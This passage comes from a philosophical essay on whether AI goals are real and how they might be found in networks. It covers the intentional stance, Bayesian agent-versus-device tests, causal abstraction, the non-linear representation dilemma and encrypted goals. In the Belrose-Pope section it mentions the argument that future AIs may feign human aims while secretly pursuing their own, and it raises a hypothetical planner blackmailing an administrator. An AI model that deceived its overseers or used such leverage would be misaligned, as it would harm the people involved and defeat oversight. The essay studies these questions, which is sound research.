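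Everyone in this dispute can accept every row of the table. Someone who wants the agent to take the other door can succeed by changing its goal, but not by moving it from microstate 1 to microstate 2. If having causal power means making a difference in this way, goals have it, and the Eleatic Principle doesn't rule them out. If it means production, whether goals have it is still an open question, as it is for temperature and the weights.

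A more awkward problem for goals is that the table sorts the microstates by the door they lead to. If "wants the left door" means only "is in a state that leads to the left door", then saying the agent went left because it wanted to is like saying a pill makes people sleepy because it has the power to cause sleep. The goal explains more if microstates 1 to 3 share other effects. For example, if someone locks the left door, an agent in any of those three states might look for the key, while an agent in one of the other three would walk past.

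## Goals as descriptions of behaviour

Suppose an agent looks for the key when the left door is locked, and returns to the door when someone leads it away. We could say it does these things because it wants to go through the left door. We could also say that wanting this just means behaving in ways like these, so that "wants" sums up how the agent behaves in many circumstances. If the second view is right, an observer can find out what a system wants without examining its internal workings.

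### The intentional stance

Dennett's intentional stance is a method of prediction. The observer treats the system as a rational agent and works out what it ought to believe, given what it has been able to perceive, and what it ought to want, given its needs or purpose. She then predicts that it will do whatever makes most sense in light of those beliefs and desires. An observer who takes the physical stance instead predicts the system's behaviour from its physical make-up and the laws of physics.

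*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses some of Dennett's examples. Newton's laws directly give the parabolic path of a falling stone, whereas saying that the stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain the path's shape. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating when the room is below the set temperature" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. The policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, is at the opposite extreme from the stone. The network plays well even without searching ahead, and a mechanical description of it is mostly a huge list of weights, while "it wants to win at Go" takes six words.

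### Ten moves through a maze

Orseau and colleagues turned the choice between stances into a calculation. They compare two families of hypotheses about a system's history, meaning its inputs and outputs so far. A device follows a rule that specifies what to do in each situation. An agent has a goal and usually takes one of the best available actions for reaching it. If the observer starts by giving each family a probability of one half, Bayes' rule implies that

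*P*(agent | history) = *A* / (*A* + *D*),

where *A* is the probability of the history averaged over all the goals she considers, and *D* is its probability averaged over all the rules.

For example, imagine a maze with 16 squares, any of which could be the goal. A figure makes ten moves, each up, down, left or right, from ten different squares, and ends up in a dead end. Every move was the best one for reaching that dead end, and no other goal fits all ten. If the 16 goals are equally likely at the start and an agent makes the best move with probability 0.9, the goal that fits contributes

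1/16 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.022.

The other goals add little because each requires at least one wrong move. If the three wrong directions share the remaining probability of 0.1 equally, each of these goals contributes at most 1/27 as much.

Now suppose the figure is a device with a table that lists one fixed move for each square. If we know nothing about the table, all four moves are equally likely for each square, so the probability of these ten moves is

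(1/4)¹⁰ ≈ 0.00000095.

The history is about 23,000 times more probable if the figure is an agent, so the probability that it is one rises from 50% to over 99.99%.

The table does badly because ten separate entries must all be right, while the agent needs only one goal. The goal also predicts the figure's moves on squares it hasn't visited, where a random table is no help. On squares it has already visited, the table does better because it repeats its moves exactly, while this kind of agent slips one time in ten. If the figure kept making the same ten moves without a slip, the device hypothesis would be ahead by the eleventh run. Orseau and colleagues largely avoid this problem by averaging over all possible error rates, so the observer can learn that an agent rarely slips.

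### What the observer brings to the comparison

Another observer might count different rules as simple. Suppose her devices follow rules of the form "move towards square *k*", one for each of the 16 squares, with the same error rate as before. Then *D* is also 0.022, and the probability that the figure is an agent stays at one half. If she divides her devices equally between these rules and random tables, *D* is about 0.011 and the probability rises to about two thirds, even though the ten moves are the same.

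So whether the figure counts as an agent probably depends on the observer's vocabulary. But the two observers rely on the same regularity, that every move leads towards the dead end, and they would make the same prediction about the next move. They disagree only about whether to call this regularity a goal or a rule. Moving towards a square also requires finding a route, because the shortest route through a maze may begin by leading away from the target. An observer who treats "move towards square *k*" as a basic rule assumes this route-finding without describing it.

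Orseau and colleagues describe a general version of this problem. Suppose that the devices are all possible computer programs, and that a program of *n* bits gets a weight of 2⁻ⁿ. Such a program could include an interpreter that takes a goal and computes the best actions. Describing an agent as a device then takes at most the interpreter's length in extra bits, however long the history is. With an interpreter of 1,000 bits, the odds in favour of an agent could reach about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ to 1, but no higher. Counting computing time as well as length weakens this limit. However, if computing time is counted for devices but not for agents' planning, almost everything may look like an agent, so the researchers suggest giving complicated goals a lower weight to compensate.

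In their experiments, a triangle moves around a grid that contains four coloured balloons, which are the only possible goals. A device's next move depends on its last move and on what is in the cell ahead. This gives 24 situations and about 280 trillion possible rules. Converting their published results into odds gives:

| Path of the triangle | Odds |
|---|---|
| In circles for 25 steps | Over 200 million to 1 for a device |
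| Straight to a balloon | About 940 to 1 for an agent |
| To a balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would have been enough | About 98,000 to 1 for an agent |
| Towards one balloon and then to another, if agents never change goals | About a trillion to 1 for a device |
| The same path, if agents can change goals | About 700 trillion to 1 for an agent |
| 100 random moves | About 12 to 1 for a device |

The two results for the change of direction show how much the outcome can depend on the observer's idea of an agent. The result for random moves is misleading in another way. Both families give these moves a lower probability than they would have if every direction were equally likely. The device family ranks first only because the calculation includes no third option.

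The classification also depends on which goals are considered. Orseau and colleagues classify a triangle that turns whenever it meets a wall as a device. They admit it is tempting to say the triangle wants to avoid walls, but think the temptation fades once we know the simple rule. They may be right, but avoiding walls was not one of the four goals in their calculation, so it did not test that description.

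### A goal for everything

In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) let the observer choose a system's supposed beliefs as well as its goal. They assume she knows the system's policy, which gives the probability of each action after any sequence of inputs. She then imagines an environment in which a success signal, hidden from the system, may occur at any step. If the policy maximises the chance of at least one success, she may treat the system as believing it is in that environment and trying to succeed there. The imagined environment doesn't have to resemble the real one.

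They prove that every system has an interpretation of this kind, though it may be trivial. In an imagined world where success is impossible, for example, every policy is optimal because none is better than any other. A system has an interpretation that fits it and nothing else if and only if it is deterministic, meaning that it never acts at random. Such a system need not be an agent. Even a stone could qualify, given a world in which success depends on behaving just as stones do.

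This rules out defining agents as the systems we can describe in terms of goals and beliefs. It is less of a problem for the Bayesian comparison, which limits the observer to a short list of goals or gives complicated goals a low weight. A goal that takes as long to state as the behaviour would also fail the compression test.

The framework also shows why goals are hard to infer separately from beliefs. A figure that turns left may want the cheese and believe it is on the left, or want to avoid the cheese and believe it is on the right. The balloon experiments avoided this ambiguity because their agents knew the layout of the grid.

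The beliefs themselves can be odd. Imagine a castaway who keeps sending distress signals and can't tell whether anyone has received one. If someone has, further signals make no difference, so her best policy is the same as if nobody had. McGregor and colleagues prove more generally that, after each step, an observer can update the system's supposed beliefs by taking into account what it sensed and did, and by assuming that it hasn't succeeded yet, even if it has. Someone merely trying to predict the environment would have no reason to add that assumption. The beliefs we infer from behaviour may therefore reflect the system's goal as well as its evidence. When memory is limited, this way of updating doesn't always work.

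### Is goal-directedness in the eye of the beholder?

McGregor and colleagues welcome multiple interpretations of the same system because they regard the intentional stance as optional. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) draw the stronger conclusion that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They mainly criticise MacDermott and colleagues' definition, under which a system is directed towards a goal to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by assuming it pursues that goal as effectively as possible.

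Some of the objections use extreme cases. If a mouse is looking for cheese in a maze that contains none, no route is better than any other, so wandering at random counts as an optimal search. If the maze instead contains a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, random movement is again optimal, and the mouse seems to be pursuing the black hole. These cases do little to undermine a test based on prediction. If a goal makes all four moves equally good, the test assigns each a probability of 1/4, which is no better than guessing, so the mouse's movements provide no evidence for that goal.

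The problem of granularity is harder. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, cheese right now or just relief from hunger. Experimenters can separate some of these goals, for instance by swapping the cheese for another piece or making the mouse wait. But an observer can always add another condition to a goal, and no finite series of tests will rule out every addition. She can prefer goals with fewer conditions, but how many conditions a goal has depends on the vocabulary she uses to describe it.

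Rajcic and Søgaard also consider two mice competing for the same cheese. If one mouse moves away from the cheese, the other has to work out whether it is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Known methods for calculating the best strategies soon become unmanageable as the number of possible decisions grows. This makes goal-directedness hard to measure in practice, but something can be hard to compute without being subjective. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that a failure to measure goal-directedness may only show that the model is inadequate.

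They conclude that such measures show only how well a formal model fits a system. That may be true, but it doesn't make the answer subjective. How close the Earth is to a sphere is also a question about fit to a model, and it has an objective answer once we agree on how to measure the difference. Observers can choose which goals to test and how to weigh simplicity, but those choices don't change how well each goal predicts the mouse's behaviour.

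### Goal realism and goal reductionism

All of these methods rely only on behaviour, and one could use them while believing that the real goal is somewhere inside the system. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reject that belief as part of their reply to an argument that future AIs will probably pretend to share human aims while secretly pursuing their own. They use "goal realism" for the view that an AI's goals are more fundamental than its behaviour and explain it. They instead defend goal reductionism, which treats talk of goals as a way of classifying patterns of behaviour. On their account, an AI learns many rules of thumb that apply in different contexts, and people may or may not find it useful to sum these up as a goal. They hold that the behaviour is more fundamental even if the AI attributes a goal to itself.

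The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who had set out the argument they were criticising, objected that this doesn't capture how goals explain human actions. He might buy a flight to New York because he wants to go there, and before he buys it, he has in mind both the goal and how the flight will help. A reductionist could reply that wanting to go to New York is still a pattern, which includes what he would do in other circumstances, such as taking a train if the flights were full. But something about him must explain why he is disposed to do these things before he has done any of them, and the thought of New York is a good candidate.

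Zack Davis, reviewing the essay about two years later, called the attempt to do away with goals "greedy reductionism", Dennett's term for explanations that skip whole levels to reach the lowest one. The charge is awkward for Belrose and Pope because they list Dennett among the philosophers who accept some form of goal reductionism. But their reductionism may be less greedy than Davis suggests. Belrose wrote in reply to another reader that they had not meant to deny that some AIs will be well described as having goals.

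Elsewhere, though, Belrose calls goals "somewhat useful fictions" for predicting behaviour in some domains. This is a stronger claim than Dennett's, which is that a goal is a real pattern if it makes behaviour predictable enough. Someone can agree with Dennett about this and still reject goal realism, because a pattern in behaviour can be real without being a separate thing that produces the behaviour. Davis's charge is more convincing against the word "fictions" than against goal reductionism itself.

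### The cost of storing goals separately

Belrose and Pope doubt that training will produce an AI that stores its current goal separately from the system that pursues it. Some writers picture AIs this way, so that changing the stored goal would immediately redirect the system. Belrose and Pope quote Beren Millidge's argument that full separation is inefficient, because the system would have to keep information that is useless for its current goal in case it is ever given another, and it couldn't take shortcuts that work for only one goal.

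In the maze with 16 squares, a system that always goes to the same dead end needs to store only one move per square, 16 in all. A system that can be sent to any square needs either 16 times as many moves or a method for working them out. Belrose and Pope add that engineers usually get better results by training a whole network for a task ("end-to-end") than by assembling it from separately trained parts.

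John Wentworth, who researches theories of agency, replied that a system can develop separate parts even if it is trained end-to-end. Evolution selects whole organisms, yet organisms are very modular. One of the two authors answered that they had looked into modularity and found the concept too vague to be useful. Wentworth accepted that nobody has a good formal definition, but pointed out that every science once had to work without formal definitions. He still thought the essay's claims about goals are probably mostly true of language models, though false of humans.

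Whether storing a goal separately is worth the extra resources must depend partly on the training. If the goal is the same in every run, there is little reason to store it separately. If it changes from run to run, as it does when people give a system instructions, something in the system has to keep track of the current goal. The argument that a separate store takes too many resources is therefore strong against a store that could hold any goal, but much weaker against one that holds the kinds of goal that came up in training.

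### The hospital planner

Belrose and Pope also argue that we may learn little about a system's overall goal from its inner objective. They imagine a hospital program in which a language model proposes *N* plans for an operation. A classifier then estimates how likely each plan is to lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and the program picks the plan with the lowest estimate. What the program does also depends on which plans the language model proposes, so we can't simply conclude that its goal is to avoid lawsuits.

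Suppose, for illustration, that 999 in every 1,000 proposals are ordinary operations, and that one is a plan to keep cleaning the operating room and never operate. Suppose also that the classifier gives the cleaning plan the lowest estimate of all. The program then chooses it whenever it is among the proposals:

| Number of plans proposed (*N*) | Chance of endless cleaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
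| 10 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% |

The classifier is the same in every row, but the program behaves like an ordinary hospital planner in the top row and like an obsessive cleaner in the bottom row. Belrose and Pope think that even with unlimited proposals, the program wouldn't scheme to prevent lawsuits, for example by blackmailing the hospital's administrator. The classifier learned from past medical plans, and they see no reason why it would score blackmail highest.

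Wentworth mostly agrees with this argument, saying that an internal "goal" doesn't have to correspond neatly to anything in the world. But he expects evolution, training and learning to push internal goals towards a rough match with natural structures. Belrose and Pope concede that real systems with inner objectives probably won't look much like the hospital program, though they expect the same basic dynamics.

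The example shows that we can't infer what a whole system will do from one part labelled "objective". It doesn't support Belrose and Pope's claim that inner goals are irrelevant. If the hospital replaced the classifier with one that predicts how well patients recover, the program would choose different plans from the same proposals. By the interventionist standard from the previous section, the inner objective is therefore a cause of what the program does, as are the proposals.

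### Fodor's frog

Belrose and Pope think goal realism leads to absurd conclusions, and they give an argument by the philosopher Jerry Fodor as an example. Frogs snap at flies. In the places where frogs evolved, small black dots in the air were usually flies, so a frog that snapped at black dots caught as many flies as one that snapped at flies. Natural selection couldn't favour one over the other. Fodor assumed there must still be a fact about whether a frog is snapping at flies or at black dots, and he attacked the theory of natural selection because it can't explain that fact.

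Following the philosopher Alex Rosenberg, Belrose and Pope reply that there is no such fact, because nothing in the physical world has a goal with perfectly precise content. Evolution only had to produce frogs that behave the right way in the situations they are likely to meet. For the same reason, Belrose and Pope think training an AI is easier than many people fear.

Wentworth agreed that Fodor was confused, but thought they had misdiagnosed the confusion. He said their claim about precise contents is either wrong or beside the point, depending on how we interpret it. He takes the most popular view among philosophers to be that the meaning of an inner signal depends on its role in the environment where it evolved. On that view, one could say that the frog's signal means "fly", because snapping at flies fed its ancestors. Wentworth regards the view as a placeholder until someone finds a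 better one.

The maze network of Mini and colleagues is a similar case. Its training left open whether it would seek the cheese or the corner, and its later behaviour largely settled the question by showing that both attracted it. Someone could likewise test a frog by throwing small black pellets past it. If it snapped at them, "it wants flies" would be too narrow. No series of tests would make the content of the goal perfectly precise, but a vague goal such as "small dark things moving nearby" can still explain a great deal, because it rules out most of what is in a pond.

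The claim that only likely situations matter is harder to defend. One reader pointed out that fertility in South Korea has fallen to 0.78 children per woman, although evolution selected humans to reproduce. One author replied that the modern world was not a relevant scenario for evolution. That is true, but people usually ask about an AI's goals because they want to know what it will do in situations its training didn't cover.

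### A planner and a lookup table

Belrose and Pope suggest that people who are reductionists in general should also be reductionists about goals. Wentworth objected that reducing goals to some mechanism inside the system would be just as good a reduction as reducing them to behaviour. Belrose and Pope had anticipated this in a note, where they admit that their argument isn't airtight. They prefer behaviour because goals supervene on it, meaning that an agent's goal can't change unless its behaviour changes in some possible situation. They add that when one thing supervenes on another, people generally take this as a sign that the second is at a lower level. Wentworth wasn't convinced, but called it a decent argument.

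We can test the argument with two programs that steer a figure to the top right square of any maze on a 4-by-4 grid. One of them, the planner, stores the goal square as a four-bit number, reads where the walls are and searches for the shortest route. The other is a lookup table with a ready-made move for every arrangement of walls and every position of the figure. There are 24 places for a wall between two squares, so the table needs 2²⁴ × 16 entries, or about 268 million. At two bits each, they would take up about 67 megabytes. (A table for a 10-by-10 grid would need more entries than there are atoms in the Earth.)

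The two programs make the same move in every maze. If goals supervene on behaviour, the programs must have the same goal. A goal reductionist can accept this, and the calculation by Orseau and colleagues would also give the same result for both programs, because it uses only their inputs and outputs. A goal realist will probably say that the planner has a goal and the table doesn't, although whoever filled in the table may have had one.

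Editing the two programs has different effects. Changing the planner's four-bit number sends the figure to another square by the shortest route in every maze where that square is reachable. Changing four bits in the table alters at most four moves, and redirecting the figure in every maze would require rewriting a large share of the entries.

What counts as a "possible situation" therefore matters. If only mazes count, then to claim that goals supervene on behaviour is to assume that the table has whatever goal the planner has, which is what goal realists deny. If edits to the program also count, the two programs no longer behave alike in every possible situation. The claim is then easier to believe, but it no longer supports goal reductionism, because how a program responds to an edit depends on how it works inside.

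Belrose and Pope argue that a change of goal with no effect on behaviour in any situation would have no practical consequences. But even if the table has no goal, the difference between the table and the planner has practical consequences. The table uses far more memory, and it has no entries for a 5-by-5 maze, whereas the planner could search one with little or no change.

Supervenience also doesn't show which of two things explains the other. Suppose that any two different infections would produce different symptoms in at least some circumstances. Infections would then supervene on the symptoms they can produce, but doctors would still explain the symptoms by the infection.

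Another argument in the note against reducing goals to brain states is that a change in someone's surroundings might change her goals without changing her brain. If so, reducing goals to behaviour has the same problem, at least if behaviour means bodily movements. As described in the previous section, a copy of the maze network would make the same moves in a game where the yellow pixels stood for a trap.

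### Behaviourism and training

Wentworth also accused Belrose and Pope of arguing for behaviourism about language models. Behaviourists tried to explain human and animal behaviour through stimuli, responses and rewards, without appealing to inner states. Wentworth said that psychologists had good reasons for abandoning this approach, and that he expected them to apply to language models too. One of the authors replied that the reasons were bad, and that psychology's many failed replications give us little confidence in the field's judgement. The same author thought the case for behaviourism is much stronger for AI anyway, because training algorithms directly make some actions more likely and others less likely.

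But the algorithms do this by changing the weights, and each weight can affect the network's response to many inputs. Making one move more likely in one maze can therefore change what the network does in mazes that were not in its training, whereas correcting one entry in a lookup table changes nothing else. How the network's behaviour changes in those other mazes depends on what is inside the network.

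Belrose and Pope also argue that goal reductionism is more useful for research. It replaces questions about an AI's goals with questions about the behaviour in its training data, which researchers can observe. They accept that the data may contain conflicting patterns and that nobody knows which will matter most in unfamiliar situations, but they think goal realism leads only to unfalsifiable speculation about an "inner actress" with alien motives. One reader replied that such speculation is unfalsifiable only if researchers never develop tools that can tell whether an AI has such motives.

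## What it takes for a goal to be realised in weights and activations

The planner in the previous section was easy to redirect because its programmer knew which four bits stored the goal square. A trained network's activations aren't labelled, and listing them doesn't show whether any of them play the role those four bits did. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) gives an exact account of when a simple high-level description is true of a network's inner workings.

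### Two models and a map

Their account compares two causal models, each of which is a set of variables with rules for how they depend on one another. In the low-level model, the variables are individual activations and the weights determine the rules. The high-level model has only a few variables, one of which might be the current target. An alignment map connects the two models by assigning a group of activations to each high-level variable and matching settings of that group to the variable's values. It can leave some activations unassigned.

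An alignment map is therefore a coarse-graining, and most coarse-grainings are useless, as the count of ON cells in the Game of Life showed. Causal abstraction adds a requirement about interventions. To intervene on a model is to set some of its variables to chosen values and let the rest follow from the rules. Let *L*(*i*) be the state of the low-level model after intervention *i*, and *H*(*j*) the state of the high-level model after intervention *j*. The alignment map gives us a translation of states, τ, and a translation of interventions, ω. The high-level model is a causal abstraction of the network if

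τ(*L*(*i*)) = *H*(ω(*i*))

for every intervention *i* that has a translation. In words, intervening on the network and then translating the result must give the same answer as translating the intervention and then carrying it out in the high-level model. This applies the interventionist idea of a cause at both levels and requires the results to agree.

### A network that chooses between two doors

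Suppose a figure stands between a red door and a blue door, which sometimes swap sides. A lamp shines red or blue, either dimly or brightly, and the figure goes to the door of the same colour. The network that controls it has three hidden units, meaning units between the input and the output. The first two have these activations (the network and all its numbers are invented for illustration):

| Lamp | First unit | Second unit |
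|---|---|---|
| Dim red | 3 | 1 |
| Dim blue | 1 | 3 |
| Bright red | 6 | 4 |
| Bright blue | 4 | 6 |

The third unit is 1 if the red door is on the left and −1 if it is on the right. The network subtracts the second unit from the first and multiplies the result by the third. The figure goes left if the product is positive and right otherwise.

Our high-level model has a "target door" variable, which is either red or blue. The lamp sets the target, and the figure goes to whichever side that door is on. Under our alignment map, the target is red when the first unit's activation is higher than the second's, and blue when it is lower.

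To test this, we copy activations from one run into another. In run 1, the lamp is dim red and the red door is on the left, so the first two units are 3 and 1 and the figure goes left. In run 2, the lamp is bright blue and the blue door is on the left, so the units are 4 and 6 and the figure again goes left. We then repeat run 1 but overwrite its first two units with the 4 and 6 from run 2. In the high-level model, the target is now blue and the doors are still where they were in run 1, so the figure should go right. The network computes (4 − 6) × 1 = −2, and the figure does go right. Since it went left in both original runs, we can't simply have copied an instruction to go left.

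Geiger and colleagues call this an interchange intervention. There are eight possible inputs here, and so 64 ways to choose a run to copy from and a run to copy into. The share of cases in which the network does what the high-level model predicts is the interchange-intervention accuracy. We can also use it to test two false hypotheses about the same network:

| Hypothesis | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
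| The first two units together carry the target door | 64 of 64 (100%) |
| The first unit alone carries the target door | 40 of 64 (62.5%) |
| The first two units together carry the direction of movement | 32 of 64 (50%) |

A unit with no effect would also score 50%, because in half of the cases the prediction is that copying changes nothing. Trained networks are seldom this neat, so Geiger and colleagues also define approximate abstraction, which measures how closely the two models agree on average over a chosen range of interventions.

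A variable can share units with other variables. In the two-door network, the difference between the first two units carries the target, and their sum carries the lamp's brightness. We could copy the difference from run 2 and keep the sum from run 1. This would give activations of 1 and 3, as if the lamp had been dim blue. Geiger and colleagues allow such interventions, which transform the activations into new variables, copy some of these, and transform the result back.

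A perfect score doesn't show that the variable is a goal. The target always matches the lamp's colour, so we could rename the variable "what colour the lamp seems to be" without changing any prediction. The case for a goal would be stronger if the same two units also changed when someone told the figure which door to use, and if copying their activations changed which key it fetched when the doors were locked.

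The copying test also can't be used on a network that always heads for the red door, because there is no run with a different target to copy from. The goal might still be present in how the weights connect the positions of the doors to the figure's movements. To test for this, researchers would have to edit the weights or set activations to values that no input produces.

### Putnam's rock

Someone has to choose the alignment map, and philosophers noticed a problem with such choices before anyone applied them to neural networks. In 1988, Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical object, even a rock, implements every finite automaton that takes no input. A finite automaton is an abstract machine with a finite number of states and rules for moving between them.

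*Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) illustrates the argument with a machine that alternates between two states, A and B. Suppose we watch a rock from 12:00 to 12:07. It is never in exactly the same physical state twice, because the radiation and gravity reaching it keep changing. We can use "A" for all the states it passes through in the first, third, fifth and seventh minutes, and "B" for all the others. The rock then goes through the sequence ABABABA, just as the machine does.

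Chalmers replied that the map must also hold for what would have happened under other conditions. If conditions around the rock had been slightly different at 12:03, it might have entered a state that our list doesn't count as A or B. If the machine has other states that it didn't enter in those seven minutes, nothing in the rock corresponds to them.

Chalmers then showed that this requirement is easy to meet. He proved that an object implements every automaton without inputs, including the states that don't come up, if it contains a clock and a dial. The clock steps reliably through its states whatever happens around it, and the dial stays wherever someone sets it. Inputs make this harder, but a record of all past inputs can replace the clock. With such a record and a dial, a device that always outputs 0 would implement a program that checks whether each number is prime and then outputs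 0 either way.

Chalmers's solution is to use automata whose states have several components. Each component must correspond to a separate region of the object, and the object must behave correctly for every combination of components. False implementations are still possible in principle, but every region would have to contain a record of all the others. With three components, the object would triple in size at each step and be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times as large after 100 steps. An object can still implement several automata at once, so observers can choose which one to describe. But Chalmers holds that whether an object implements a particular automaton is an objective question.

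### Any algorithm in any network

The copying test meets Chalmers's first demand, since it checks what the network would do in other circumstances. But researchers often relax his demand for separate regions, because networks tend to spread a variable over many units. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, examined what happens if the alignment map may begin with any invertible transformation of the activations in a layer. They proved that, for interventions that copy values from other runs, every algorithm for a task is then a causal abstraction of every network that satisfies five assumptions:

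- The possible inputs can be put in a numbered list, as texts and digital images can.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
- In every layer, there are activations that would lead to each possible output.
- The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables a unit of its own, in the right order, with a spare unit in every layer.
- The network solves the task correctly.

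Sutter and colleagues prove that the second assumption almost certainly holds for transformers, the type of network behind most language models, when their weights are random and one ignores rounding. The third assumption can fail for models with very large vocabularies, though it seems to hold in practice.

The two-door network shows how the proof works. The hypothesis that the first two hidden units carry the direction of movement scored only 50%. Someone who still wants to claim that the network uses a "direction" variable can transform the three hidden units into three new variables, each a single number that identifies the whole input, and assign the first to "direction". When she copies that variable from one run into another, the first number identifies one input and the other two identify a different input. No ordinary run produces this mixture, so she can choose which activations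 it becomes when she reverses the transformation, and she chooses activations that make the figure go the way her hypothesis predicts. Once she has done this for all 56 such mixtures, her hypothesis scores 64 out of 64, but only because she has put the correct answers into the transformation, without changing the network.

Chalmers had similarly warned that requiring an object to have several components adds nothing if an arbitrary function of the object's whole state can determine each component.

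Sutter and colleagues also tested whether researchers could learn such maps from data, using invertible neural networks of various sizes as the transformation. In one task, a network with only 16 units in each hidden layer had to say whether two pairs of items were either both equal or both unequal. For two of the three algorithms they tried, the accuracy of linear maps fell substantially in the third layer, as earlier researchers had found, but non-linear maps were nearly perfect in every layer. The most complex maps scored over 80% even when the network was untrained, with random weights.

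They then tested Pythia language models on completing sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The algorithm has one inner variable, which records the order of the names. The largest model they tested, with 410 million parameters, began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps. But with an eight-layer transformation, the algorithm matched the model almost perfectly throughout training, even before the first step. Untrained models don't satisfy the fifth assumption, so the theorem doesn't cover these results.

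Some maps exist but are hard to learn. A third algorithm for the equality task, which copies the first item and then computes the answer in one step, stayed at about 50% with every type of map. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their transformations were too small.

### Which maps should count

One response is to allow only linear maps, such as the difference between the first two units. This restriction makes sense because networks compute largely by taking weighted sums, so later layers can easily use such a difference. In the Pythia experiment, linear maps also did well only when the model itself had learned the task. But Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that language models represent the days of the week on a circle and numbers on a helix, which a linear map may not capture. They also found that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy, which suggests that even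 a linear map can itself partly learn the task.

Whether a network stores its target linearly doesn't depend on how we search for it. If we choose to search only for linear maps and find none, the network may just store the target in some other way.

A more general restriction is to prefer simple maps. Chalmers discusses a similar proposal about the rock, which is to rule out Putnam's states as "unnatural", but doubts that anyone can make this precise enough. Sutter and colleagues likewise know of no principled way to weigh a map's complexity against its accuracy. They point out that an earlier debate about probes (small models trained to read information from activations) also ended without agreement.

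The compression test from earlier suggests where a boundary might lie. The defender of the "direction" hypothesis had to choose left or right for each of 56 mixtures. Her map saves nothing, because those choices take 56 bits and give her only 56 correct predictions of left or right. With 100 levels of brightness instead of two, there would be 400 inputs, and she would need a choice for each of 159,600 mixtures. The rule "red if the first unit is higher" is short and would stay the same. The test clearly separates these two maps, though borderline cases would still depend on the language in which we describe the maps, as they do for Dennett's frames.

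The simplicity of the transformations can also show something about training. Late in the Pythia model's training, transformations with one or two layers were enough for a perfect match, whereas at the start only much larger ones worked. Since the kinds of map stayed the same throughout, the change must have been in the model. This trend isn't arbitrary, even though it would be arbitrary to say that the algorithm becomes real at exactly two layers.

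We can also require a map to work on inputs that were not used to construct it. If the lamp becomes brighter than ever before and the first two units are 10 and 8, the short rule gives red as the target, while the list of 56 choices has no entry for this case. We don't decide whether a map passes such a test, but we do choose the new inputs, and some choices make the test too easy. Sutter and colleagues got their near-perfect scores on examples that they had kept out of the maps' training data. When they also made sure that no name appeared in both the training and test data, accuracy was low.

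All three restrictions therefore depend partly on our choices and partly on facts about the network. Researchers can reduce the risk of being misled by those choices if they run the same search on an untrained network of the same design. If the untrained network scores just as high, the score is no evidence that training produced a target.

### A goal under encryption

The difficulty so far has been that there are too many maps, but there can also be a good map that nobody can find. Jessica Taylor (writing as jessicata, 2025) develops such a case in *Homomorphically encrypted consciousness and its implications*, and credits it to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson.

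Homomorphic encryption lets a computer work on encrypted data without decrypting it. A toy version for addition uses a secret number, say 57. The owner of the data adds 57 to each number, so 3 and 4 become 60 and 61. Someone else adds these and returns 121, and the owner subtracts 57 twice to get 7. Fully homomorphic encryption works for any computation. Researchers generally believe that some versions could resist even quantum computers, though nobody has proved it.

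Taylor assumes that a computer simulating a brain could be conscious. She argues that encrypting the simulation would not change this if the key were nearby, because the encryption would be just another layer of software, and anyone could decrypt the results. Moving the key a centimetre away shouldn't matter either, nor should repeating the move until the key is a light year away. Destroying the key there can't immediately affect the computer, so she concludes that the encrypted mind is probably still conscious. The state of the computer determines what the mind believes, but no feasible computation could work out those beliefs from that state.

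People who doubt that computers can be conscious will reject the starting assumption. *Ambiguous encryption implies that consciousness cannot be simulated* (2020) uses a simplified form of homomorphic encryption to argue that no algorithm could generate the experiences of a particular typical human being.

We can avoid this dispute by encrypting the two-door network instead, along with the lamp, the doors and the figure's moves, and then destroying the key. The target still supervenes on the state of the computer, and there is still an alignment map, which decrypts the state and then compares the first two units. This map is far from linear but fairly short, since it consists of the key, a decryption program and the old rule. It works for new inputs and any number of runs. Nobody can find it, though, because that would mean breaking the encryption.

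If the key were as long as the data, we could choose one that turned the data into any other record of the same length, including one in which the figure always wanted the other door. This would be like Putnam's rock, because all the content would come from the key. A short key can't do this for a long record, so we learn something about the encrypted computation when a short key yields a working two-door network.

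The example shows that "fixed by the lower level" and "present at the lower level" can mean different things. Being fixed requires very little, since a rock's exact state fixes even Putnam's labels for it. If a goal is present when there is a reasonably short map under which interventions at the two levels match, then the encrypted target is present. If a goal is instead present only when a feasible computation can find it, the target would become present when someone found a copy of the key, although nothing in the computer had changed. That seems more like a change in what people can know about the network.

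Taylor thinks that if physics doesn't efficiently determine the contents of an encrypted mind, there are three possibilities. The contents may not be efficiently computable even from everything that is real, reality may have more computing power than physics allows, or reality may contain higher-level information that physics leaves out. She finds the first possibility the least intuitive, and either of the other two would make strict physicalism false. J Bostock, a reader, replied that the first is the most intuitive, because there is no reason why knowing a brain's physical state should make the mind's contents easy to compute.

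Bostock's reply is convincing, at least for goals. The product of two huge prime numbers determines what those primes are, even if no computer could find them in a reasonable time, and nobody concludes that the primes exist in addition to the product. Likewise, if the target supervenes on the state of the computer, that state determines the target, even if nobody can work out what it is.

Ordinary training doesn't encrypt a network, so researchers have a better chance of finding any goals in it. But if they find none, they have ruled out only the kinds of map they tried.

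## What experiments have found inside trained networks

The goal of the planner on the 4-by-4 grid is easy to read and to change, takes up almost no memory, and works in one maze after another. A trained network rarely offers all of this at once, so it helps to separate four claims that an experiment might support:

1. Reading: the activations reveal what the network is pursuing, beyond what its input already reveals.
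2. Steering: changing those activations changes what the network pursues.
3. Small weight sets: a small set of weights fixes what the network pursues.
4. New situations: the effect holds in circumstances unlike those in which researchers found it.

Evidence for one of these claims may not support the others. A probe may detect information that the network never uses. Steering can also mislead, because a large enough change to the activations will disrupt almost any network's behavior. Without controls, both kinds of result are therefore weak evidence.

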